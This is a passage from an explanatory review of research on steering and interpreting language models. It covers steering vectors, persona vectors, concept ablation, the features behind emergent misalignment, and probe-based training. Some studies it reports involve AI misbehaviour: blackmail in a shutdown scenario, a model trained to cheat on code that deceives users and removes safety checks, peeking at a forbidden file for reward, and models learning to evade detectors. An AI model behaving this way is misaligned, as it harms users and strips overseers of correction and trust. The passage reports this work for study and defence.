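Finding where a behaviour is determined in a model doesn't show that a change there will control it. Phi-4 is a counterexample under the usual methods of locating a behaviour. Nor does controlling a behaviour by changing one part of the model show that it is determined there, since changing random attention heads worked too. A researcher who wants to make both claims needs separate evidence for each.

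Locating a pattern can still help in changing it, even though a single counterexample shows that it doesn't guarantee control. The same procedure gave at least some control in four of the five models in the sign study, and the language direction worked in all seven of Srivastav's models. The developer of patient diners could reasonably start at the layer where "sent it back" pulls ahead. She will probably have to try other layers too, and if she has enough examples to train an edit, she may not need to look for the layer at all.

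The results also leave open whether deeper understanding would be a better guide. Most of these studies tested only the lower grades of understanding, knowing where a pattern is or what to call it. None worked out which change to make from a full account of how the model gets from the text to the behaviour. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably improve model editing at some point.

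The experiments also provide little evidence about whether understanding helps to predict side effects or to check that a change has worked. Tracing didn't predict the damage to similar facts, but that is a much narrower side effect than a model praising dictators after it learns to write bad code. The experiment with random heads is a reason for caution about checking, because if many parts of a model can produce the same change in behaviour, a developer who monitors only the part she has located may miss a change made somewhere else.

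## What predicts that a pattern can be used for steering

A steering vector affects the text only through the layers after the one where the developer adds it. Two directions can be equally easy to find and label, yet one may have a strong effect on those later layers while the other has none. This would explain why location and clear labels have predicted steering so poorly.

A model can have a concept and still respond little to steering towards it. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested saved copies of one model from different points in its pre-training. A prompt could get the model to express anger fairly early, but steering towards anger had little effect until about 68% of the way through. The steering strength was the same for every copy, so the earlier copies might have responded to a different strength.

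Several recent studies measure how the later layers respond. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) gives the most general account. It starts from a single small push and calculates how much that push raises the probability of words that express a concept.

### From a push to a change in probability

Suppose a developer adds a small amount $\alpha$ of a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to an activation. The remaining layers turn the activation into logits $\mathbf{z}$, the scores of the possible next tokens. If the push is small enough, every logit changes in proportion to it:

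$$\Delta\mathbf{z} \approx \alpha J\mathbf{v} = \alpha\mathbf{u}$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian for this one text, whereas the Jacobian lens uses an average over many texts. The vector $\mathbf{u}$, the *logit push*, lists how much each token's logit rises per unit of $\alpha$.

The model then converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating it gives

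$$\Delta p_i \approx \alpha\,p_i\,(u_i - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_j p_j u_j$$

Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average $\bar u$, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Now let $r_i$ be 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for every other token. The concept's probability is $\sum_i r_i p_i$, and its change per unit of push is

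$$\sum_i r_i p_i (u_i - \bar u) = \sum_i p_i r_i u_i - \Big(\sum_i p_i r_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i p_i u_i\Big) = \text{Cov}_p(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{u})$$

This is the covariance between the concept's tokens and the logit push, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is always the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$\text{Cov}_p(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{u}) = \underbrace{\sigma_p(\mathbf{u})}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(\mathbf{r})}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{u})}_{\text{alignment}}$$

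*Capacity* is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another, regardless of the concept. It is zero if the direction has no effect on the later layers.

*Responsiveness* is how much room the text leaves for the concept, and it doesn't depend on the vector. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of $q$, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. It is largest when $q$ is 0.5 and almost zero when the concept is nearly impossible or nearly certain. This fits the study of sign errors, in which Phi-4 gave its wrong signs the largest leads and was the hardest model to steer.

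*Alignment* is how far the push favours the concept's tokens over the others. It runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose the model is continuing *The soup was cold, so she* and has only three possible next tokens, "warmed", "sent" and "threw". Only "warmed" expresses patience, so $\mathbf{r}$ is (1, 0, 0). A steering vector for patience produces the logit push (1, 0, −1), which favours "warmed" and discourages "threw". With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average push is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, and the change is

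$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.35$$

per unit of push. If the story had said that there was a fly in the soup, the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.6 and 0.39. The same logit push then has an average of −0.38, and the change is $0.01 \times 1.38$, or about 0.014.

| Story | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold soup | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Fly in the soup | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.014 |

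The effect is 25 times smaller in the second story, although the vector is the same and changes the logits by the same amount. In a real model, the change in the logits would probably depend on the story too.

A vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect. If its logit push in the first story were (1, 2, 0), the logit of "warmed" would rise by 1, but the probability-weighted average logit would rise by 1.1. The probability of "warmed" would therefore fall by 0.05 per unit of push.

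### The three factors in real models

This calculus holds exactly only for tiny pushes. Shafran and Geva studied how much the factors vary in practice, and whether the formula still works for pushes large enough to be useful. They used 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Another language model wrote sentences that expressed each concept, along with neutral sentences. A concept's tokens were those that appeared in its sentences but not in the neutral ones. This definition is rough, because an unrelated word could count just because it was missing from the 243 neutral training sentences.

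The residual stream in these models has several thousand dimensions, but capacity was limited to the equivalent of 23 to 47 of them, or about 1%. The directions the output was sensitive to varied with the text. Difference-of-means vectors had 26% more capacity than linear probes and 90% more than random directions.

One test of responsiveness tracked which tokens gained probability during steering. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Random directions gave the same result, so it comes mainly from the text. This limit still leaves many tokens that steering can promote, since 2.5% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens.

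To test alignment, researchers calculated the direction that would best promote a concept at one point in a text, then tried it in other texts. The direction kept less than a tenth of its alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later layers. A direction tuned to a single text will fit that text's peculiarities, so an average over many texts may transfer better.

They then added difference-of-means vectors in 16,000 web passages and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness alone reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering towards a concept could make it less likely. The predicted effect is the product of the three factors, so a low value of any one necessarily lowers it, and the experiment showed that the actual effects followed the same pattern.

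In one example, the model reads "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and is pushed towards "green". The last position has the highest capacity, but its alignment is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Pushing at the earlier word has 3.2 times the predicted effect of pushing at the last position, even though it comes seven positions before the answer.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models towards treating the answer to a factual question as unknown. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it repeated it in at least four. Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often where they had been uncertain and wrong, but only 2 to 5 points more often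 where they had been confident and wrong. A random push with a matched side effect also had more effect on uncertain wrong answers, but the difference was smaller. A likely explanation is that models are less responsive to steering when they are confident, because they give little probability to any other reply.

Alignment can vary for a good reason. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B, testing each one in many different texts. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction. In one task, the model saw a string of random words, then the start of the same string again, and had to supply the next word. A feature that helps with copying has no single set of tokens to promote, because the word it supports is different each time. Features tied to facts, such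 as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these still usually varied along several directions.

A feature can have a clear function and be important to a model's output without giving developers a usable steering vector. For example, a model writing a story about diners might need a feature for "do what this character did last time", even though developers couldn't use that feature to make a diner patient.

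### Why good detectors make poor steering vectors

The earlier politeness example had one direction that was best for detecting politeness, (1, −1), and another that was best for changing it, (2, 0). Sadeghi and Becker studied the directions in between. They used the family

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{d}$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the difference of means, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class. In the politeness example, that variation comes from length, which adds the same amount to both numbers. If length has a variance of 1, then

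$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (1+\lambda,\,-1)$$

A $\lambda$ close to 0 gives the detector (1, −1). With $\lambda = 1$ the direction is (2, −1), and with $\lambda = 10$ it is (11, −1), which is nearly the difference of means.

The researchers compared these directions at the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. In the three models they tested, the best directions for detecting truthfulness and positive sentiment were at or near the equivalent of $\lambda = 1$, while the best for steering were between the equivalents of 10 and 316. They repeated the test at ten depths, and in 59 of 60 cases the best range for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best range for detection.

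For truthfulness, steering with the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means, but for sentiment it worked about as well.

Shafran and Geva tried to make better steering vectors from probes. A probe can rely on a number that separates the two sets of texts but later layers don't use. So they measured the capacity of directions across the training texts, kept the 128 with the highest capacity, and trained a probe that could use only those. They call the result a *causal probe*.

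The causal probe's detection accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary probe. The median steering score, which combines concept expression and fluency, rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. But ordinary probes are a weak baseline for steering, as AxBench had shown. Causal probes often did only about as well as a plain difference of means, so a developer who already uses that method would gain little by switching. The experiment is more useful as evidence that low capacity is one reason good detectors steer badly.

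The three factors also helped Shafran and Geva choose where to add the vector. At each step of text generation, they predicted the effect of adding it at every earlier position, then added it only at the best quarter. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, this steered better than using a random quarter, by 44% on average. Mistral's score rose from 0.25 to 0.40 out of 1.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

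Developers using sparse autoencoders have usually chosen a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this often finds the wrong kind of feature, because some features mainly respond to what is in the text and others mainly affect what the model writes next.

An *output score* distinguishes the two. The logit lens, applied to a feature's direction, gives the 20 tokens the feature seems to promote. The model then receives the neutral opening "In my experience," and the feature is turned up strongly for one prediction. If one of those tokens becomes very likely, the score is close to 1.

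A feature in layer 8 of one model responded to the word "primary" and had an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 for words such as "hair". When it was steered at a suitable strength, the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. In both models tested, features in the first half of the network mostly responded to the input, features in the last third mostly affected the output, and few features did both.

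Arad and colleagues then returned to AxBench, the benchmark on which autoencoder features had done so badly.

| Steering method, Gemma-2-9B | Score at layer 20 | Score at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
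| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is about right relative to AxBench's original figures. The gain over their own rerun was a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. The selection also drops every concept whose feature fails the test, whereas the scores for prompting and ReFT-r1 cover all the concepts. The output score predicts well which features will work, but it doesn't help a developer whose concept has no such feature.

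Like Wang and colleagues' way of choosing features, this one doesn't require anyone to understand the features it selects.

### What a feature connects to

A description of a feature could also cover the later features it influences. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, tested whether including them helps people tell apart features that look the same. They asked a model to name the colour of grass in one word. Two features in its middle layers were active on the word "green" in similar texts, and both seemed to promote tokens related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

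To see why, the researchers listed the later features that each feature connects to, ranked by the strength of the connection and by how the features activate together in ordinary text. The feature that had no effect led to features for writing colours as hex codes, the six-character codes used on web pages. The one that had an effect led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". This suggested that the first feature would matter when the model had to write a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

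They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the right one. The score is

$$\frac{\text{rank of the right feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

so 0 is perfect, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
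|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts, and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts, and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen features whose usual descriptions looked alike. Connections improved the ranking, but it was still far from perfect, and ten groups is a small test. Goel and colleagues present this as an early result, like one shared at a lab meeting.

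Researchers examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a shutdown scenario like the one in which Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. Haiku normally recognises this scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Most of the features connected to later features about discussing desperation, but one connected to features about acting on it. Only turning up that one made the model resort to blackmail. Here, knowing part of the mechanism made it possible to pick out the right feature from several with similar names.

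### A weak push before a strong one

A developer can also try weak steering to predict the effects of stronger steering. *Predictive Memory Localization* compared this method with using information about location. For each of 3,000 questions on science, mathematics and common sense, the researchers made directions that favoured the right answer over a wrong one. They added each direction at a strength of 0.1, forwards and backwards, and tried to predict its effects at 0.25 and 0.5.

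The researchers counted an effect only if it was larger than the effects of 95% of random directions. They also looked for damage to closely related knowledge and to unrelated abilities. In their example, the question is how long a molecule takes to lose a certain amount of magnetic polarisation, and the related question is about a constant used in the same experiment.

The table shows how well each outcome could be predicted for 500 of these questions in Qwen3-1.7B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The basic information was the model's initial confidence, the type of question, the layer and the method for making the direction. The information about location included how well the direction separated right answers from wrong ones at that layer.

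| Outcome at higher strengths | Basic information | Location added | Weak push also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | 0.663 | 0.678 | 0.798 |
| Damage to related knowledge | 0.577 | 0.568 | 0.840 |
| Damage to unrelated abilities | 0.537 | 0.535 | 0.822 |
| Intended effect without damage | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.783 |

Location added almost nothing to the predictions, while the weak push improved all of them. Results were similar in two other small models. This is to be expected if the effects of steering grow fairly smoothly with its strength. The finding is still useful because the researchers could predict damage as well as success.

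Using the predictions to choose a steering strength for each question, or to decide not to steer, caused less damage to related knowledge than using one fixed strength. Damage fell from 6.0% to 1.8% of cases when the goal was to suppress an answer, and from 5.2% to 2.2% when the goal was to promote one. This method took fewer than three trials per case instead of 26.

However, steering often had little effect. In the main study, on Qwen3-1.7B, the best method's directions had the intended effect without damage at some strength in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions. The best result in any model was 31.2%, in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 7.2% for random directions. The researchers measured only how strongly the model favoured one given answer over another. When the model wrote freely, steering didn't reliably correct its mistakes. The researchers could also predict only the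 kinds of damage they measured.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, ran a similar test on whole responses. They steered three small models at many strengths, producing 1.4 million responses, and labelled each one as too weak, successful or too strong. They trained a classifier to predict the label by comparing the model's activations with and without the steering vector over the first six tokens. The classifier scored about 0.7 out of 1 on new concepts, using F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A developer can therefore abandon many bad settings after a few words.

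### How much can be known without a push

Some structural properties of a model help predict how easily it can be steered before anyone intervenes. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how strongly they had to turn up an autoencoder feature to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose directions were close to those of many others needed a smaller push. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between this crowding and the strength required was −0.546. The researchers' explanation is that pushing one feature also pushes its neighbours, which helps if they affect refusal too.

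The link was weaker in Llama 3.1, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.27, and it disappeared in the deepest layer Khan and colleagues tested in Gemma-2-2B. They had also filtered the features with a test like the output score, so they had already intervened once before measuring crowding. The neighbours that make a feature easy to steer might also cause side effects, a question they left for later work.

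*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that, in four models, easily computed statistics about a feature somewhat predicted the side effects of steering it. The useful statistics differed between models, so a developer would have to run some interventions on her own model to find out which to trust.

### Where finding and steering overlap

The most useful information in these studies is how a direction affects the rest of the network, and researchers got much of it by intervening on the model. The output score comes from one strong push, and *Predictive Memory Localization* used a weak one. Calculating a Jacobian doesn't change the model, but the Jacobian describes the effect of a tiny push. The connections between features are the clearest example of reading the model before steering it, but researchers still had to suppress features to find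 out which predictions were right.

The developer in the patient diners example therefore has little reason to finish finding the pattern before she starts to steer. She could make several candidate vectors and test each one by adding it weakly, at a few layers and in a range of stories. She would keep those that made "warmed" more likely where it was already plausible and changed little elsewhere. Steering the model this way would also teach her more about it.

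But what she learned might not amount to an explanation. A program can compute capacity, alignment and the output score and use them to rank vectors, much as gradient descent uses gradients that nobody reads. She could use these numbers to choose vectors well and still be unable to describe how the model represents patience. Of these studies, only the work on connections tested whether a description that people can read helps predict steering. It helped modestly in a test with ten groups of features.

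## Using internal readings to guide training

A steering vector works only while someone keeps adding it to the model's activations, and it often weakens some of the model's abilities. A developer can instead use readings of the model's internals to guide further training, then deploy the new weights without a steering vector. These procedures combine finding a pattern with steering it. To show that the internal readings are worth the effort, they must outperform the best methods that use only outputs.

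### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave the name *persona vector* to a direction for a character trait. Suppose the developer of patient diners worries that her stories will also teach the model to give in to everybody. She could make a vector for submissiveness in three steps:

1. Ask the model a set of questions under an instruction to be submissive, and again under an instruction to be assertive.
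2. Have a judge model discard the answers that don't show the intended trait.
3. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each set of answers, and subtract the assertive average from the submissive one.

A persona vector is a difference of means computed from examples the model writes itself. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these vectors form early in pre-training and still steer the model after post-training, which fits the persona selection model.

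A developer can use the vector to screen training data. For each prompt, she takes the average activations on the training answer, subtracts those on the model's own answer, and measures the difference along the vector. If the vector is (1, 0) and the averages are (4, 1) for the training answer and (1, 1) for the model's own, the training answer scores 3. She can then look at the highest-scoring examples before training on them. A judge model could also read the examples, so the score is useful only if it catches some that the judge would pass.

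She can also use the vector while the model trains. In *preventative steering*, she adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. This works like an inoculation prompt. Suppose the training data contains a submissive answer to which the model assigns a probability of 0.18, a logit of −1.5. To raise the probability to 0.99, ordinary training has to add 6.1 to the logit. If the vector already adds 4.5, training has to add only 1.6. When she removes the vector, the probability falls to 0.52, so the model has still learned some of the trait, but less than it would have from ordinary training.

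In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared preventative steering with methods that don't read activations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions. The table averages their results over the four datasets.

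| Method | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Incoherent, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Penalty on drift | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Selected good examples added | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

A high figure in the middle column means the model still learned from its data with the defence in place. A developer with harmless data would want that too.

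The penalty on drift raises the loss when the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's, and it blocks learning indiscriminately. When the researchers taught the model arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached at most 1%. Using the persona vector did not cause this drop in accuracy.

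The last method picks extra training examples by output probabilities alone. For each example in a general dataset, the researchers measured the error of an aligned model and the average error of several misaligned ones, and preferred examples where the gap was large relative to the aligned model's error. They discarded refusals and added 5% of such examples to the harmful data. This prevented the spread of misalignment about as well as the persona vector did, and the model learned its subject fully, but the persona vector produced fewer incoherent answers. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable.

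The evil vector interfered with reinforcement learning. On school mathematics, ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the vector at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38%. Added examples and inoculation prompts did no harm. The vector probably does harm because the model learns from its own attempts in reinforcement learning, and the vector makes those attempts worse.

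Side effects can also appear in behaviour with no obvious connection to the trait being steered. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught them either to flatter users or to invent facts. At the highest strength tested, steering against invented facts left that trait at 70% or more in every model, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell by 39 to 85 percentage points. Much of that fall may only have reversed an effect of the fine-tuning data, which had weakened refusals.

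Steering against flattery had smaller effects on safety, and their direction varied by benchmark. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the success rate of attacks on one benchmark started and ended at 48%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another rose from 42% to 59%. Scores for general knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the rise in compliance. These results also came from single runs.

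### Removing a concept during training

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *concept ablation fine-tuning*. Instead of supplying the unwanted trait during training, they removed its directions so that the model would have to learn the task some other way. As Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe it, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model normally, and subtract its activations before training from those after it.
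2. Find the main directions in these differences, either as the directions along which they vary most or as sparse autoencoder features.
3. Have a person or another model read the texts that most activate each direction, and select the directions for the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again with those directions removed, then stop removing them.

If the columns of $Q$ are the selected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the removal is

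$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - QQ^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

Suppose the first activation in the two-weight soup model, which has activations of (2, 1) and weights of (−1, 0.5), tracks submissiveness. Removing it during training changes the activations to (0, 1). Each weight's gradient is proportional to its activation, so only the second weight changes. On a new text with activations (1, 0), the probability of "warmed" therefore stays at 0.27, whereas ordinary training would have raised it to 0.69.

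A real network has more ways to produce the same behaviour. Riché and colleagues tested concept ablation in nine experiments, each with one trait the model should learn, such as answering in French, and one it shouldn't, such as the broad misalignment that comes from training on dangerous advice about extreme sports. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave better trade-offs than concept ablation. The test was somewhat unfair to concept ablation because the researchers used a modified version that took the activation differences from another source, while in four experiments they used the best of three variants for the other two methods. The error bars were also wide.

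Internal methods should have an advantage where a prompt can't bring out the trait. For example, a safety-trained model refuses an instruction to produce hate speech, so an inoculation prompt doesn't elicit the trait. In three experiments of this kind, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods and concept ablation was only slightly better. Preventative steering did well in two of the three.

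But Riché and colleagues' own method did well in all three without reading activations. They trained a low-rank adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait, froze it, attached it while a second adapter learned the task, and then discarded the first. The frozen adapter serves the same purpose as a persona vector. Adapters of this type also gave the best average trade-offs across the nine experiments, though by an uncertain margin.

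Choosing the right concept to block can matter a great deal. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a control in which researchers blocked one of two equal-sized sets of autoencoder features while fine-tuning a clinical model. Blocking features for artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while blocking features related to mortality made them worse. The benefit therefore came from knowing what the features stood for, not from blocking features in general.

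### The features behind emergent misalignment

Step 3 of concept ablation requires somebody to recognise the unwanted concept. This is hard with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on a narrow fault such as insecure code, because the code doesn't show which concept to look for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for that concept inside GPT-4o at OpenAI.

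Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a language model's middle layer, using pre-training text. They then ran the model on 44 prompts, before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. Next they turned up each of these in the original model, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They kept the ten features that most strongly made the original model misbehave, and found that turning them down made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers concentrated on working out what the ten features represented only after these tests.

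The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that have a model play a character. Several of the others were related to sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while turning up a satire feature did make it state falsehoods. The features therefore explain the model's behaviour in more detail than "the model became evil" does, though the researchers say their understanding of how features relate to behaviour is limited.

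Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four open models. One feature made 62% of answers misaligned in a Gemma 3 27B model fine-tuned on good data, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning any of the models on bad data. However, only a fifth of the features they selected by description caused misalignment, and how much a feature's activation rose didn't predict its effect. The descriptions still helped, because the selected features had average misalignment rates of 2% to 5%, compared with 0.2% or less for random features from the same pool, which were tested in three of the models.

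Wang and colleagues then tested whether the toxic persona feature could warn of misalignment. They trained models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that was bad. Misalignment appeared in their behavioural test when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. The feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5%, when the test still showed no misalignment. The activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model showed 0% misalignment on the main test, but in other tests it deceived users and removed safety checks more often.

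This is the best case in the study for reading the model's internals, because the main behavioural test gave no warning. But a simpler check might have worked for the mixed datasets. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one, though the checker would still have to recognise it. The researchers had also chosen the feature because they knew which misbehaviour it caused. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100. They didn't test whether someone who had never seen the misbehaviour could have identified these features as its cause.

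Repairing the model didn't require the features. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, about 120 examples in all by their account, the misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, the score was 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some didn't return to the original level within 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

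A small amount of ordinary retraining therefore achieved almost all of the improvement on the main measure, without steering any feature. The features provided an explanation of why the effects of training on one fault had spread, and a sign of trouble before the main test showed any. Wang and colleagues don't claim that light retraining would work on every kind of misalignment.

### One decoder for reading and steering

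In all these procedures, someone has to turn a reading into an intervention. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) uses one network for both the reading and the intervention. This network, called the *decoder*, is a copy of the target model trained to answer questions about the target's activations.

To make the training data, the researchers put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary question, and had another language model write questions and answers about how the target model would behave. The dataset had 16,732 entries about goals, personas and supplied information. In the main experiments, which used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they took activations from layer 15 and inserted them at the start of the decoder. They often left out the activations for the instruction, because a decoder that always received them might just copy the instruction's words. In those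 cases they supplied only the activations for the question that followed, which already contained information from the instruction because of attention.

To test the reading, the researchers told the target to play one of 25 scientists. The decoder received activations from the user's messages only. GPT-4 received the whole conversation, including the target's replies, but not the hidden instruction. The decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did. In one example, the replies fitted both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, who worked on codes, but the activations showed which one the target was playing. In this test, the reading clearly contained information that the outputs didn't.

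To steer, a developer writes a question $q$ and the answer $a$ she would like to be true, such as "Is the assistant biased?" and "No". The decoder gives that answer some probability $p_D$, and backpropagation supplies the gradient

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \ln p_D(a \mid \mathbf{h},\,q)$$

which shows how to change the activation $\mathbf{h}$ to make the answer more likely. In practice, Pan and colleagues carried the gradient back into the target's weights, so the result is a fine-tuned model that no longer needs the decoder.

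Replacing the decoder with a linear probe shows how this works and where it can go wrong. In the politeness example, the probe subtracted the second number from the first. With a cut-off halfway between the two classes, it assigns the neutral activation (1, 1) a politeness probability of $\sigma(1-1-1) = 0.27$. The gradient is (0.73, −0.73), and one full step along it moves the activation to (1.73, 0.27) and raises the probability to 0.61. But politeness changes only the first number, so half of the step is wasted on the second. The gradient of any reader points towards whatever raises the probability that reader assigns, which can include changes unrelated to politeness. A decoder is more flexible than a probe, because its gradient can differ from one activation to the next, but it can have the same problem.

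Pan and colleagues tested steering on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain a stereotype. An unbiased model would assign both sentences the same probability, so the difference in log-probability would be 0 and the stereotyped sentence would be more likely in 50% of pairs.

| Method | Average difference | Stereotype preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.05 | 64.3% |
| Prompt | 3.95 | 67.9% |
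| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.61 | 64.5% |
| Training to imitate a steering vector | 4.38 | 61.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 3.82 | 61.7% |
| LatentQA | 3.70 | 60.9% |

LatentQA did best, and was the only method with a statistically significant improvement on both measures. Its lead over direct preference optimisation is small, given margins of error of 0.09 and 1.2 points on the two measures. A bigger practical difference is that both fine-tuning methods learned from about 2,000 labelled sentences much like those in the test, while LatentQA used ordinary instructions and a description of the goal. This is close to what Panickssery hoped for when she argued that some changes are easiest to specify in a model's own concepts, although the developer still had to put the goal into words.

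Like an Activation Oracle, the decoder may produce plausible but unfounded answers, and its training covered only three kinds of instruction. Barez and colleagues also list whether the learned mapping generalises as one of the method's open problems.

### Rewards from a detector

A reading can also be part of the reward in reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a model that learned to retract or correct its own false claims, with probes scoring each attempt. The base model judged from the text whether the answer was legible and on topic, because the probes could not be expected to track those qualities. The fall in invented claims came more from corrections inserted into the text than from the model becoming less prone to make such claims.

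*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a probe as a penalty instead. In one task, a correct answer after $n$ attempts earns $0.8 + 0.2/n$, so a model that peeks at a forbidden file can earn 1 on its first attempt, while an honest one that needs five attempts earns 0.84. The penalty subtracts up to 0.4 for each standard deviation by which a run's probe reading exceeds the group average, and readings below the average raise the reward at the same rate. At the full 0.4, a cheating run one standard deviation above the average would earn 0.6, and an honest run one below would earn 1.24. The penalty suppressed cheating on a task called Countdown, and the effect carried over to chess. The probe improved on an obvious method based only on behaviour, discarding runs that broke the rule, which hadn't reliably stopped the cheating.

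Training against a detector can make the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to evade detection while keeping the behaviour. FAR.AI, a non-profit institute, reports on its *Research* page that such training can still reduce deception, but only if the detector catches a large share of deceptive answers and a strong penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's. In one of the studies, training *off-policy*, on answers the model didn't generate itself, also helped.

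### Models with built-in concepts

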